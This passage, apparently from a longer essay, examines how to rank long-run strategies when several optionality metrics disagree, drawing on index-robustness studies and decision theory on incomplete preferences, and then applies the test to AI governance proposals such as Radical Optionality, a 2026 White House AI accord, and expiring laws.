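These figures also change with the length of the list. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranks when coin tosses decide which options go in each set. For five options, the shares are slightly higher than Foster's figures imply, because coin tosses sometimes produce identical or empty sets, which are easy to rank.

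| Options on the list | Set inclusion | Sen's ranking, position by position | Size and best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 87% | 91% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 49% | 79% |

To compare two sets under Sen's ranking, we go down the list of options from best to worst and count how many each set has so far. Set A ranks at least as high as set B only if A's count is never lower than B's. A longer list has more points at which the set that was ahead can fall behind, so the ranking settles a smaller share of comparisons.

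The ranking by size and best option always covers at least two-thirds of pairs. For sets A and B, the best option found in either set is equally likely to be in A alone, in B alone or in both. The best options therefore tie a third of the time, and size settles the order. In the remaining cases, the set with the worse best option is larger at most half the time, so at most a third of all pairs stay unranked.

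Both rankings do well because they assume that everyone puts the individual options in the same order. Two parents who disagree about which careers are good could not use either ranking. When people order the options differently, the number of metrics grows and the share of ranked pairs can fall quickly.

Suppose k metrics rank strategies without ties and are unrelated, so that each is equally likely to put either of two strategies first, whatever the others do. The first metric puts one strategy ahead, and each of the other k − 1 agrees with probability one half. All of them agree with probability

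(1/2)^(k − 1), or 2^(1 − k).

Two unrelated metrics rank half of all pairs in the same order, five agree on about 6%, and ten agree on 0.2%. With ten such metrics and a hundred strategies, we could expect to rank about ten of the 4,950 pairs.

### Metrics that tend to agree

Reasonable metrics are rarely unrelated. A plan that leaves more futures open will often leave more kinds of future open too. Statisticians measure this tendency with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they are the same. Without ties the two shares add up to 1, so

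share of pairs on which two metrics agree = (1 + τ)/2.

A tau of 0.6, for instance, means that the metrics agree on 80% of pairs.

Three metrics also have an exact formula. On any pair of strategies, either all three agree or they split two against one. If we compare the metrics two at a time, we find three agreements in the first case and one in the second. Let a be the share of pairs on which all three agree. The three two-way shares then add up to 3a + (1 − a), or 1 + 2a. Replacing each two-way share with (1 + τ)/2 and solving for a gives

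a = (1 + τ₁₂ + τ₁₃ + τ₂₃)/4.

Three unrelated metrics all agree on a quarter of pairs, as before. If the tau between every two metrics is 0.6, all three agree on 70%. With more than three metrics, the taus no longer determine this share, but they do limit it. The metrics can't all agree on more pairs than the two that agree least often, so the share is at most (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the lowest tau.

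Similar metrics therefore leave more pairs ranked, but their agreement may not tell us much. Someone could take the count of futures, make nine slightly different copies of it, and report that ten metrics agree on nearly every pair, even though the copies add little evidence to the original.

Whether similarity among the metrics matters depends on why we wanted them to agree. If each metric represents the values of a different group of people, every group has a reason to accept the ranking, even if their values are much alike. If we use the metrics to check one another, their agreement is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed.

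### Country rankings when the weights vary

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, scores countries on health, education and income. For many years the score was an unweighted average of the three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had a strong argument for equal weights, and critics objected to them from the start. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) determines which country rankings would stay the same if the weights changed.

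The method starts with a chosen set of weights, such as a third for each component. It then takes a fraction ε of each weight and lets the total taken be redistributed among the components in any way. At ε = 0 only the original weights are allowed, and at ε = 1 any weights are. At ε = 0.25, each of three equal weights can fall to 0.25 or rise to 0.5. A comparison is robust at ε if no allowed weights reverse it.

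The largest ε that a comparison survives takes only a few lines to derive:

1. Let G be the first country's lead at the starting weights.
2. Let L be its largest deficit on any one component. If it has no deficit, no weights can put it behind, and the comparison is fully robust.
3. If there is a deficit, the worst thing a critic can do is put all the movable weight on that component. The lead then becomes (1 − ε)G − εL.
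4. This stays at zero or above as long as ε is no greater than G/(G + L).

Suppose one country leads another by 0.3 on health and 0.2 on education but trails by 0.1 on income. At equal weights its lead is (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.133. The largest deficit is 0.1, so the comparison survives up to 0.133/0.233, or about 0.57. At that point the weights are 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, and the two countries tie.

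Two comparisons with the same lead can differ greatly in how much they survive, as these pairs from the 2004 data show.

| Comparison | Lead at equal weights | Largest deficit on one component | Largest ε it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | none | 1 |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.28 |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.14 |

Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components. Ireland was ahead of Canada on education and income but behind on health, and moving 0.05 of the weight from each of those two components to health is enough to reverse their order. The two leads look equally secure from the published scores alone.

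Across all 177 countries, 69.8% of comparisons were fully robust, meaning that one country was at least as good as the other on every component. When only a quarter of the weight could vary (ε = 0.25), 91.8% of comparisons were robust. The share fell almost linearly as ε rose from 0 to 1, by about 3 percentage points for each increase of 0.1.

The taus explain why so many comparisons survived. Tau was 0.55 between education and health, 0.58 between education and income, and 0.66 between health and income. With these values, the formula for three metrics gives (1 + 1.79)/4, or just under 70%, almost exactly the share that Foster and colleagues counted.

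Agreement was far lower in other indices. The Index of Economic Freedom covers areas such as trade, taxation and property rights. The Environmental Performance Index comes in versions that group the same underlying data into two, six or ten components. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs that all k components would rank the same way if the components were unrelated, which is 2^(1 − k).

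| Index | Components | Fully robust comparisons | If components were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental Performance | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

Foster and colleagues show that adding components reduces agreement only if the new components disagree with each other. Entering the same component three times and splitting its weight among the copies leaves every comparison as robust as before. Each part of the two-part environmental index hides disagreements that someone has already settled by choosing weights. Bundling conflicting metrics together before testing a ranking can therefore make it look robust.

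The same work raises the problem that agreement between metrics may be weak evidence. In 1991, Mark McGillivray criticized the Human Development Index as redundant because its components gave nearly the same ranking as the index itself. That same correlation makes the rankings robust, and Foster and colleagues leave open how to balance robustness against redundancy. Still, life expectancy and income are different things, and a country can do well on one and badly on the other, so their agreement seems to be stronger evidence than agreement between two formulas that count the same futures.

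The overall share may also overstate how useful the method is to someone making a decision. Most pairs of countries are far apart, and few people need an index to compare Norway with one of the poorest countries. In a revised version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) reported that only 4 of the 45 comparisons among the ten highest-scoring countries were fully robust, and that only 20 survived even at ε = 0.25. People choosing a long-run strategy will probably have a shortlist of serious candidates, which may resemble the top ten countries more than the full set.

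### Choosing the range of weights

The results depend on ε, which sets how far the weights may move and is hard to choose. Few people could say whether their confidence in equal weights is 75% or 60%. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest instead asking people to agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component. They argue that a weight of zero makes no sense in an index meant to cover several things, and that a weight near one makes little more sense.

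One analysis of the Human Development Index allows health and education each a weight between 0.1 and 0.7, and income a weight between 0.05 and 0.9. Income's weight can reach only 0.8, because the weights sum to 1 and the other two are at least 0.1 each. Infinitely many sets of weights are allowed, but only the five at the corners of the range need to be checked. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate as weight moves from one component to another, so if any allowed weights reverse a comparison, the weights at one of the corners also reverse it.

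Seth and McGillivray used the bounds to study whether 123 countries had really improved in each of six consecutive periods between 1980 and 2013. Using the plain average, they found that only 33 countries (27%) improved robustly in all six. With the geometric mean, which the index adopted in 2010, 36 did.

When Seth and McGillivray compared 1980 directly with 2013, all 123 countries had improved on the plain average, and 110 of them had improved robustly. Fewer than a third improved robustly in all six periods between those years, but that is a much harder test, and one bad spell for income was often enough to fail it. Another 73 countries improved robustly in four or five of the periods.

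Changes over a generation were usually large enough that the weights didn't matter, but changes over five years often weren't. From 1980 to 1985, the plain average rose in 111 countries, but only 78 of those improvements were robust. We might likewise expect metrics to agree about strategies that lead to very different futures, and to disagree about small adjustments to one strategy.

### From countries to futures

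In one case the mathematics carries over unchanged. Foster and colleagues point out that we can treat each preference a person might turn out to have as a component, with the value of the best option under that preference as its score and the preference's probability as its weight. Arrow's ranking then corresponds to the starting weights, and the effective freedom ranking corresponds to full robustness. For values of ε in between, a ranking has to hold across a range of probabilities.

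In Jill's choice of training course, the technical course leads the care course by 6 if she turns out to prefer technical work and trails by 4 if she prefers caring work. At equal probabilities its average lead is 1, so the comparison survives until 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the probability is moved to caring work. That move lowers the chance that she prefers technical work from 0.5 to 0.4, the point where the two courses tied before.

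Most optionality metrics are harder to fit into this scheme because they have no common scale. This matters for partial robustness but not for full robustness, because a plan that leads on every metric still leads if we rescale one of them. Suppose plan A has four futures of three kinds and plan B has five futures of one kind. If we average the raw counts, A leads by 0.5 and has a largest deficit of 1, so its lead survives up to ε = 0.33. If we first divide each count by the highest score any of the five plans achieves, the same lead survives up to ε = 0.54. Because the choice of scales changes ε, anyone who reports an ε for a pair of strategies should also say how they chose the scales.

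Optionality metrics differ in more than their weights. One takes a logarithm, another counts groups, and a third uses only the best option under each preference. Laurens Cherchye and colleagues tested something closer to this in 2008 by varying how the Human Development Index's components were scaled and combined, as well as their weights. According to Seth and McGillivray, nearly 75% of the comparisons in the 2002 index were reversible. The 70% that survive when only the weights change may therefore be a poor guide to how many would survive across different types of metrics.

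Rich countries can pay for schools and hospitals, so income, education and health tend to rise together. Strategies for the long-run future may involve more trade-offs. For example, the strong world government proposed to guard against terrorist weapons would protect the number of futures but reduce their diversity. If the strategies mostly involve such trade-offs, the taus between metrics could be close to zero or negative, and the results would be more like those for the Environmental Performance Index.

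None of these figures directly measures how often optionality metrics agree about real strategies. Foster counted sets drawn from an abstract list, and the other studies compared countries. Agencies can survey incomes and life expectancy, but the futures that a strategy leaves open have to be forecast. A direct study would need several forecasters to list those futures independently for the same strategies, so that the metrics didn't agree just because they used the same list. It would also need to report results for close competitors separately, because 70% of comparisons can survive overall when only 4 of 45 survive at the top.

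## Choosing when the metrics disagree

The metrics are most likely to disagree about closely matched plans, and someone still has to choose one of those plans. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) calls this "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to act even if they haven't finished judging. Anyone who ranks plans only where every metric agrees therefore needs some way to choose among the plans left unranked.

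### Best and maximal

An option is best if it ranks at least as high as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative ranks above it. When a ranking covers every pair, a maximal option is also best. When it leaves some pairs unranked, there may be several maximal options and no best one, and Sen argues that a reasonable person can then choose any maximal option.

None of the five plans is best on both counts. A and B are both maximal, because no other plan dominates either. A dominates the other three, so the choice is between A and B.

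Sen's illustration is Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. Even without identifying a best option, it had good reason to eat from either stack, since both were better than starving. A planner who delays can make the same mistake. If putting off the decision closes every future except a1, then waiting amounts to choosing plan D, which both A and B dominate.

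### Two harmless swaps and a worse plan

Choosing any maximal option becomes risky when there is more than one decision. Suppose a planner has plan A and somebody offers her B in exchange. The two are unranked, so she accepts. A year later she swaps B for E, since those two are also unranked. She started with four futures of three kinds and now has two futures of two kinds. A dominates E, even though neither swap looked like a mistake.

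Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could charge people for going through it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that a rational person leaves no pair of options unranked. He grants that this pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since nothing forces the planner to accept either swap. He thinks her mistake was accepting the first swap. When she was offered E, A was no longer available, and E was no worse than the only alternative left. A cautious planner would have kept A, because giving it up could lead to something worse but not to anything that ranks above it.

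Gustafsson then shows that this kind of caution can backfire. His example works with the plans if we add plan G, a larger version of B that leaves a1 to a7 open. G dominates B, while A, C and E are each unranked against both G and B. The planner holds A and knows that she will get four offers in turn: C, E, G and B. She can accept only one, and she keeps A if she refuses them all. She works backwards:

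1. At the last offer she would choose between A and B. They are unranked, so she might end up with either.
2. If she refuses G, she might therefore end up with B, which G dominates, and she cannot get anything that ranks above G. Caution tells her to take G.
3. At the offer of E, she is in effect choosing between E and G. They are unranked, so she might take either.
4. If she refuses C, she might therefore end up with E, which C dominates, and she cannot get anything that ranks above C. Caution tells her to take C.

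So she gives up A for C at the first offer, even though A has more futures and more kinds of futures, and she could have kept it by refusing every offer.

### Remembering what was turned down

*There are no coherence theorems*, by Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), defends unranked pairs with a policy of never choosing an option that ranks below one you turned down earlier. Under this policy, a planner who has given up A for B will refuse E. The four offers are no longer a trap either, because she will not take B after refusing G, or E after refusing C, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep A.

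EJT also proves that the policy never makes the planner act against her own ranking, provided that her ranking is transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she turned down A earlier, and the policy now rules out plan X because A dominates it, leaving her with Y. Taking Y would go against her ranking only if X dominated Y. But then A would dominate Y too, and the policy would have ruled out both. The policy can leave her with no permitted plan only if A dominates every remaining plan, and since she knows which offers are coming, she would not have turned down A in that case.

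Surprises are harder to deal with. Suppose she swaps A for B, and then an unexpected war closes off B and leaves her with C or E. A dominates both, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more workable version, in which the planner first finds the acceptable options among those still open, and considers the options she rejected earlier only when choosing among these. Here she takes C, because C dominates E.

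One worry about this version is that, as her past refusals accumulate, the planner will come to behave as though she had a complete ranking. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this does not happen if no unforeseen options arise, and that if they do, there is a permanent limit on how far her behavior can move in that direction.

Gustafsson objects that the policy honours a sunk cost, because A is gone by the time E is offered and only the comparison between B and E should matter. Two planners could hold the same plan and accept the same metrics, yet one would refuse E while the other could accept it, only because the first once had A. The objection would be serious if the policy made a planner take a plan that ranked below another. But B and E are unranked, so refusing E is consistent with everything she believes about the two plans, and she can safely try B because she knows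 she will refuse E.

Institutions will find the policy harder to follow than individuals do. A ministry that swaps A for B and loses the file will see only B and E. After an election, the new ministers may have the file but ask why an option that their opponents refused should bind them. If they accept the same two counts, the answer is that E would leave the country with fewer futures, and fewer kinds of future, than it had under A. If they use other metrics, the old verdict may not hold. For example, a metric that counts only b2 ranks E above A. The file should therefore list the futures that each rejected plan left open, as well as the verdict, so that a successor can compare the plans again.

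Another rule needs no file. In *Why Not Subagents?*, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. A planner who likewise switches only when every metric favours the new option would refuse to trade A for B, because B has fewer kinds, and so would never reach E. But the rule favours the current option, so a planner who starts with B keeps B.

The veto can also block improvements that take two steps. Suppose the only way from C to A is through B. B has fewer kinds than C, so the planner stays with C, although A is better than C on both metrics. She could avoid this by judging the whole route at once, but an institution can do that only if whoever is in charge halfway through is willing to finish it.

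### Rules that go beyond unanimity

A planner who wants more guidance can add a rule for choosing between maximal plans. The table applies three such rules to the five plans. The first keeps every plan that is best under at least one metric. The majority rule ranks one plan above another if it scores higher on more metrics than the other does. The regret rule measures how far each plan falls short of the top score on each metric, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

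| Metrics consulted | Maximal | Best under at least one metric | Majority winner | Smallest worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures and kinds | A, B | A, B | A and B tie | A |
| The same, plus a near copy of the futures count | A, B | A, B | B | A |
| The same, plus a near copy of the kinds count | A, B | A, B | A | A |

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) attributes the first rule to Isaac Levi, who proposed it for people unsure which probabilities to use. The rule makes no difference to the five plans, but it can eliminate a compromise. Suppose a new plan, F, leaves open five futures of two kinds. A, F and G are all maximal, but A has the most kinds and G has the most futures, so F is best on neither count. F isn't best on any weighted sum either. If each future adds x and each kind adds y, F beats A only if x is greater than y, and beats G only if y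 is greater than 2x, which can't both be true when x and y are positive.

Dropping F makes sense if one of these metrics is correct and the planner doesn't know which, because F then can't be the best plan. It makes less sense if the metrics represent different groups of people, who might all find F acceptable.

The majority rule depends heavily on who chooses the metrics. Adding the table's near copy of the futures count, which gives an extra tenth of a point for each kind, makes B win by two metrics to one. Adding the near copy of the kinds count, which gives an extra tenth of a point for each future, makes A win instead. The metric that triples the weight of the a-futures would also give B the majority. Neither near copy affects the intersection ordering, because both are weighted sums of the original counts.

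Majorities can also go round in circles. Suppose three metrics count the a-futures, the b-futures and the c-futures separately.

| Plan | a-futures | b-futures | c-futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| M | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the three metrics rank K above J, two rank L above K, and two rank J above L, so none of these three plans wins under majority rule. Two metrics also rank M above L, so a planner could switch from J to K to L to M with a majority of metrics favoring each switch. She would end up with M, which is J without its only c-future. This is worse than going from A to B to E, because there the planner could refuse E without going against her ranking, which did not put E above B. Here she can stop only by going against a majority of the metrics.

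The regret rule is much less sensitive to near copies, since only the largest shortfall counts, but it needs a common scale. On the raw counts, A falls one future short of B, and B falls two kinds short of A, so A wins. But this treats a missing future as being as bad as a missing kind. If a future is worth x and a kind is worth y, the largest shortfalls are x for A and 2y for B, so B wins when x is more than twice y. The weighted sum gave the same condition, so a planner who could not agree to an exchange rate between futures and kinds still needs one to minimize regret.

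The result also depends on plans that nobody chooses. If we add G to the five plans, A falls three futures short of the top score, while B falls two futures and two kinds short. On the raw counts, B now does better than A.

If the only options are A, F and G, the regret rule can pick F, the plan that Levi's rule eliminates. When we measure each shortfall as a share of the top score, the worst shortfall is 33% for F, 43% for A and 67% for G. A planner should therefore choose a rule before seeing which plan it favours.

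### Gambles over option sets

Planners rarely know which futures a strategy will leave open, so they choose between gambles over option sets. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) starts with two gambles on a fair coin. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first gamble pays less on tails, but it is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more, and for some amounts it is likelier. It therefore stochastically dominates the second, and anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it.

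People disagree about this principle when some outcomes are unranked. Suppose a coin toss determines which plan each of two strategies leads to.

| Strategy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Old | C | B |
| New | G | A |

Because G and C are unranked, as are A and B, the new strategy's result will not rank above the old one's however the coin lands. Some philosophers conclude that the planner need not favour the new strategy. But the new strategy stochastically dominates the old one, because it offers an even chance of A, which dominates C, and an even chance of G, which dominates B.

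Francis and Gustafsson favor stochastic dominance. Their opponents argue that the planner may defer to a fully informed version of herself, who would not rank the new strategy's result above the old one's. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this argument would also support mistaken conclusions. For example, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that a fully informed self would prefer one of the bets, but she may still be right not to bet.

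Judging strategies state by state can also produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the planner favours a strategy whenever it does better in at least one state and worse in none.

| Strategy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | B | C |
| II | C | A | B |
| III | B | C | A |

She favours I over II because of state 1, II over III because of state 2, and III over I because of state 3. Yet all three strategies give her the same one-in-three chance of each plan.

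The usual definition of stochastic dominance has to be revised when some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. Lederman (2023) gives an example in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, crediting it to Jeffrey Russell. In a version of it, one gamble has a 70% chance of scoring 2 on both of two metrics and a 30% chance of scoring 0 on both. Another is equally likely to score (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2). The usual definition favours the first gamble, although 30% of the time it gives a result worse than anything the second can produce. Under the revised definition, one gamble is better than another if both can be divided into slices of equal probability and paired so that each slice of the better gamble is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. The new strategy passes this test, with A paired with C and G paired with B.

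Stochastic dominance leaves many gambles unranked. To rank more of them, a planner could average each gamble's score on every metric, much as Arrow averaged over preferences, and require all the averages to agree. Suppose she can choose between F for certain and a coin toss between A and G. The toss averages 5.5 futures and 2 kinds, while F gives 5 futures and 2 kinds, so the toss ranks above F. But she would be ranking it there while knowing that neither A nor G ranks above F.

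Negative dominance allows one gamble to rank above another only if some possible outcome of the first ranks above some possible outcome of the second. Lederman finds the principle plausible because people never receive a gamble itself, only one of its outcomes. He proves that it conflicts with independence, a standard axiom under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, preserves their order.

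To show the clash, we write (2, −1) for a gain of 2 on one metric and a loss of 1 on the other. We assume that a result with a gain on one metric and a loss on the other is always unranked against no change. We also assume that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes when they differ on only one metric.

1. An even chance of (2, 0) or (−2, 0) is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 2) or (0, −2).
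2. By independence, an equal chance of all four results is also as good as no change.
3. Improve (−2, 0) to (−2, 2), and (0, −2) to (2, −2). By independence, the gamble now ranks above no change.
4. Two of its results, (2, 0) and (2, −2), differ on only one metric and average (2, −1). The other two average (−1, 2). By independence, an even chance of (2, −1) or (−1, 2) ranks above no change.
5. Both of those results involve a loss on one metric, so neither ranks above no change. Negative dominance is violated.

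The proof still works if large enough gains on one metric can make up for losses on the other, as long as some trade-offs remain unranked.

Lederman gives up independence. He shows that negative dominance and stochastic dominance are consistent with a theory that uses averages only when all the possible outcomes of a gamble are ranked against one another. A and G are not ranked against each other, so the toss between them stays unranked against F.

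Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. They imagine a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts could sensibly prefer the certain job, even if she could not rank it against either possible outcome of the gamble. They think negative dominance depends too much on overall rankings and too little on the reasons behind them.

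Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue against unranked pairs altogether. Suppose two people could each become an artist or a banker, and these lives are unranked even if the artist's life improves slightly. In the first lottery, a coin flip determines which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, which seems to make it better overall. But each of its outcomes is unranked against every outcome of the first, so it can't be ranked higher under negative dominance. Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in unranked lives would do best to reject negative dominance.

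A planner who requires agreement between average scores has already rejected it, because averaging satisfies independence. She still has to be careful after the coin lands, when she will hold either A or G, both unranked against F. If she then swaps her plan for F, she will end up with the plan she had ranked below the toss. She also has to choose a scale. If she scores plans by the logarithm of the number of kinds, the toss averages 0.79 and F scores 1, so the toss no longer ranks above F.

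Averages are easier to defend for a planner who faces many similar gambles, since gains and losses tend to even out. But a civilization may choose its long-run strategy only once, and it would then end up with either A or G.

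## What the test says about proposed AI strategies

Several proposals for handling advanced AI rest on the claim that they keep options open. Nobody has counted the futures that any of them would leave open, so we can apply the test only by reasoning about them. Doing so still shows which value judgements and forecasts each proposal needs.

### Goods for any destination

The broadest proposal is in the philosopher Will MacAskill's Forethought essay about aiming for an intermediate state of society, which he calls a viatopia, meaning roughly "by way of this place". John Rawls described primary goods, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low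 risk of catastrophe.

A list like this works much like an intersection ordering, so it gives no ranking when a strategy gains one good but loses some of another. In MacAskill's example, society could either speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination.

Preserving optionality is one of several further conditions that MacAskill thinks would help a society steer. People should also be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. Stability makes optionality harder to preserve, because a constitution that is hard to overturn is also hard to correct.

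MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The definition doesn't mention options. Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of reaching it, and otherwise a future worth nothing, has an expected value of 60 and qualifies. A society that keeps a thousand futures open but usually ends up in one worth 30 would not qualify. As with the option to stop a bad future, the value of keeping futures open depends heavily on who will choose among them.

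### Five metrics and a date

More specific strategies need a fixed list of metrics. Here are five, the first four of which apply on January 1, 2050:

1. the number of long-run futures that could still come about
2. the number of distinct kinds among those futures
3. the number of ways of life that the least powerful people could secure for themselves, whatever anyone else did
4. the share of major decisions, such as who owns distant stars, that people could still reverse
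5. Foster's effective freedom ranking, applied from the day the strategy begins

The fifth metric starts earlier because people who die before 2050 also have preferences. Its options are the lives that each strategy makes possible, and it excludes any preference for ruling over other people. This metric is the hardest of the five to satisfy because a single contrary preference can block a ranking.

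Nobody knows how any of these strategies would turn out, so each comparison uses the strategies' average scores across possible outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's group score could replace the third metric, but nobody could calculate it for a whole civilization.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid restrictive AI rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later. The proposal rests on four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Governments will have to oversee the technology in some way because it would matter so much for national security. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until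 the need is obvious.

Under their plan, AI companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to a government office. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. New laws would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Governments would also hire experts, test models and help companies guard their models against theft.

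Agencies would be able to update the definitions in AI rules, because fixed ones go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million.

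This plan probably does better than leaving AI to the market on futures, kinds and reversibility. A government that has built the capacity to regulate can still decide not to, so the hands-off futures remain open. If a crisis forces it to act, it can do something more precise than a blanket ban. Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws for a similar reason. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so it would be unlikely to repeal such a ban or to fill the gap with federal rules.

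The third metric is harder to satisfy because Winter and Bullock mainly count the options of governments. They want to give "democratic governments access to as many options as possible", but the least powerful people benefit only if governments use those options well. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities. One reader replied that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder for the agency to build an expert staff.

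Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because of this danger. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use such powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But people might want a government to have those powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock would rely on oversight by elected politicians and would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that many of their measures, such as safety testing, would do little to help a government threaten its citizens. That seems right for testing and whistleblower protection, but it is less clear for a large store of confidential information about the most capable models, which an abusive government would also find useful.

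The plan's result on the fifth metric depends on its drawbacks. Suppose someone is seriously ill and hopes that AI will help researchers find a treatment in time. If the plan slows research at all and does nothing else for this person, they are worse off, and the plan no longer dominates. Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a "negligible impact on innovation".

Winter and Bullock's best evidence concerns reporting. A rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months, and none of the AI companies it covered objected to the basic idea. But Winter and Bullock themselves describe audits as "not quite as light-touch". The announcement of the essay, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), promises only to avoid "significant costs" and accepts that some safety measures slow innovation. Winter and Bullock also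 want governments to hire more leading experts than governments currently need, which would take some of those experts away from research.

A short delay doesn't necessarily rule the plan out. Suppose the plan delays the treatment by a week but makes a botched crackdown less likely, and such a crackdown would delay the treatment by two years. The patient gains on average if the plan cuts the chance of a crackdown by more than about one percentage point. So the plan must prevent more delay than it causes, and nobody has measured either amount.

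Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on capacity. They argue that even a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over, but some impacts would be too small for that to be true. A government that paid for more AI experts by cutting vaccination programmes would also probably leave the least powerful people with fewer options.

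Others would rather impose strict rules now. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For instance, the personal computer soon made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete. They add that regulations are hard to change once in place. However, if dangerous systems arrive before the new institutions are ready, early rules might do better on all five metrics. People who expect that can still support the measures, as Winter and Bullock point out, but they also have reason to want restrictions.

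### Who hears from the auditors

By December 2026 the United States was moving towards outside audits of AI companies, though no law required them. On September 29, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

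CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates the White House announced on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance.

Winter and Bullock wanted audits to be part of a system that would show governments when to act, but under the accord, auditors report to company boards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For now, the accord gives options mainly to the companies. It states that turning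 its measures into law may eventually make sense, and auditors who had gained experience by then would be useful.

The order of the steps matters too, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues about OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. Audits and the proposal's other main requirements depend on prerequisites that it doesn't state. Winter and Bullock would set up transparency and reporting rules before audits. The federal reporting rule never took effect because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. Winter and Bullock also note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart receives.

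Voluntary promises score well on reversibility, since a company can drop them at any time, but this also makes them weak protection for everyone else. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to the outgoing administration. Only some explicitly said they would.

### Laws that expire unless someone renews them

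MacAskill suggests more direct ways to keep options open in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), though he warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful. One is to have major new laws and institutions expire after, for example, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

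MacAskill thinks expiry dates are most useful where people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems or the governance of a project to build superhuman AI. Suppose a treaty gives a governing board control of such a project. If the board's authority expires after 20 years, later voters can extend it, change it or let it end, whereas they may have no way to take back permanent authority. The expiring version probably does better on all five metrics, as long as somebody other than the board decides whether to renew it.

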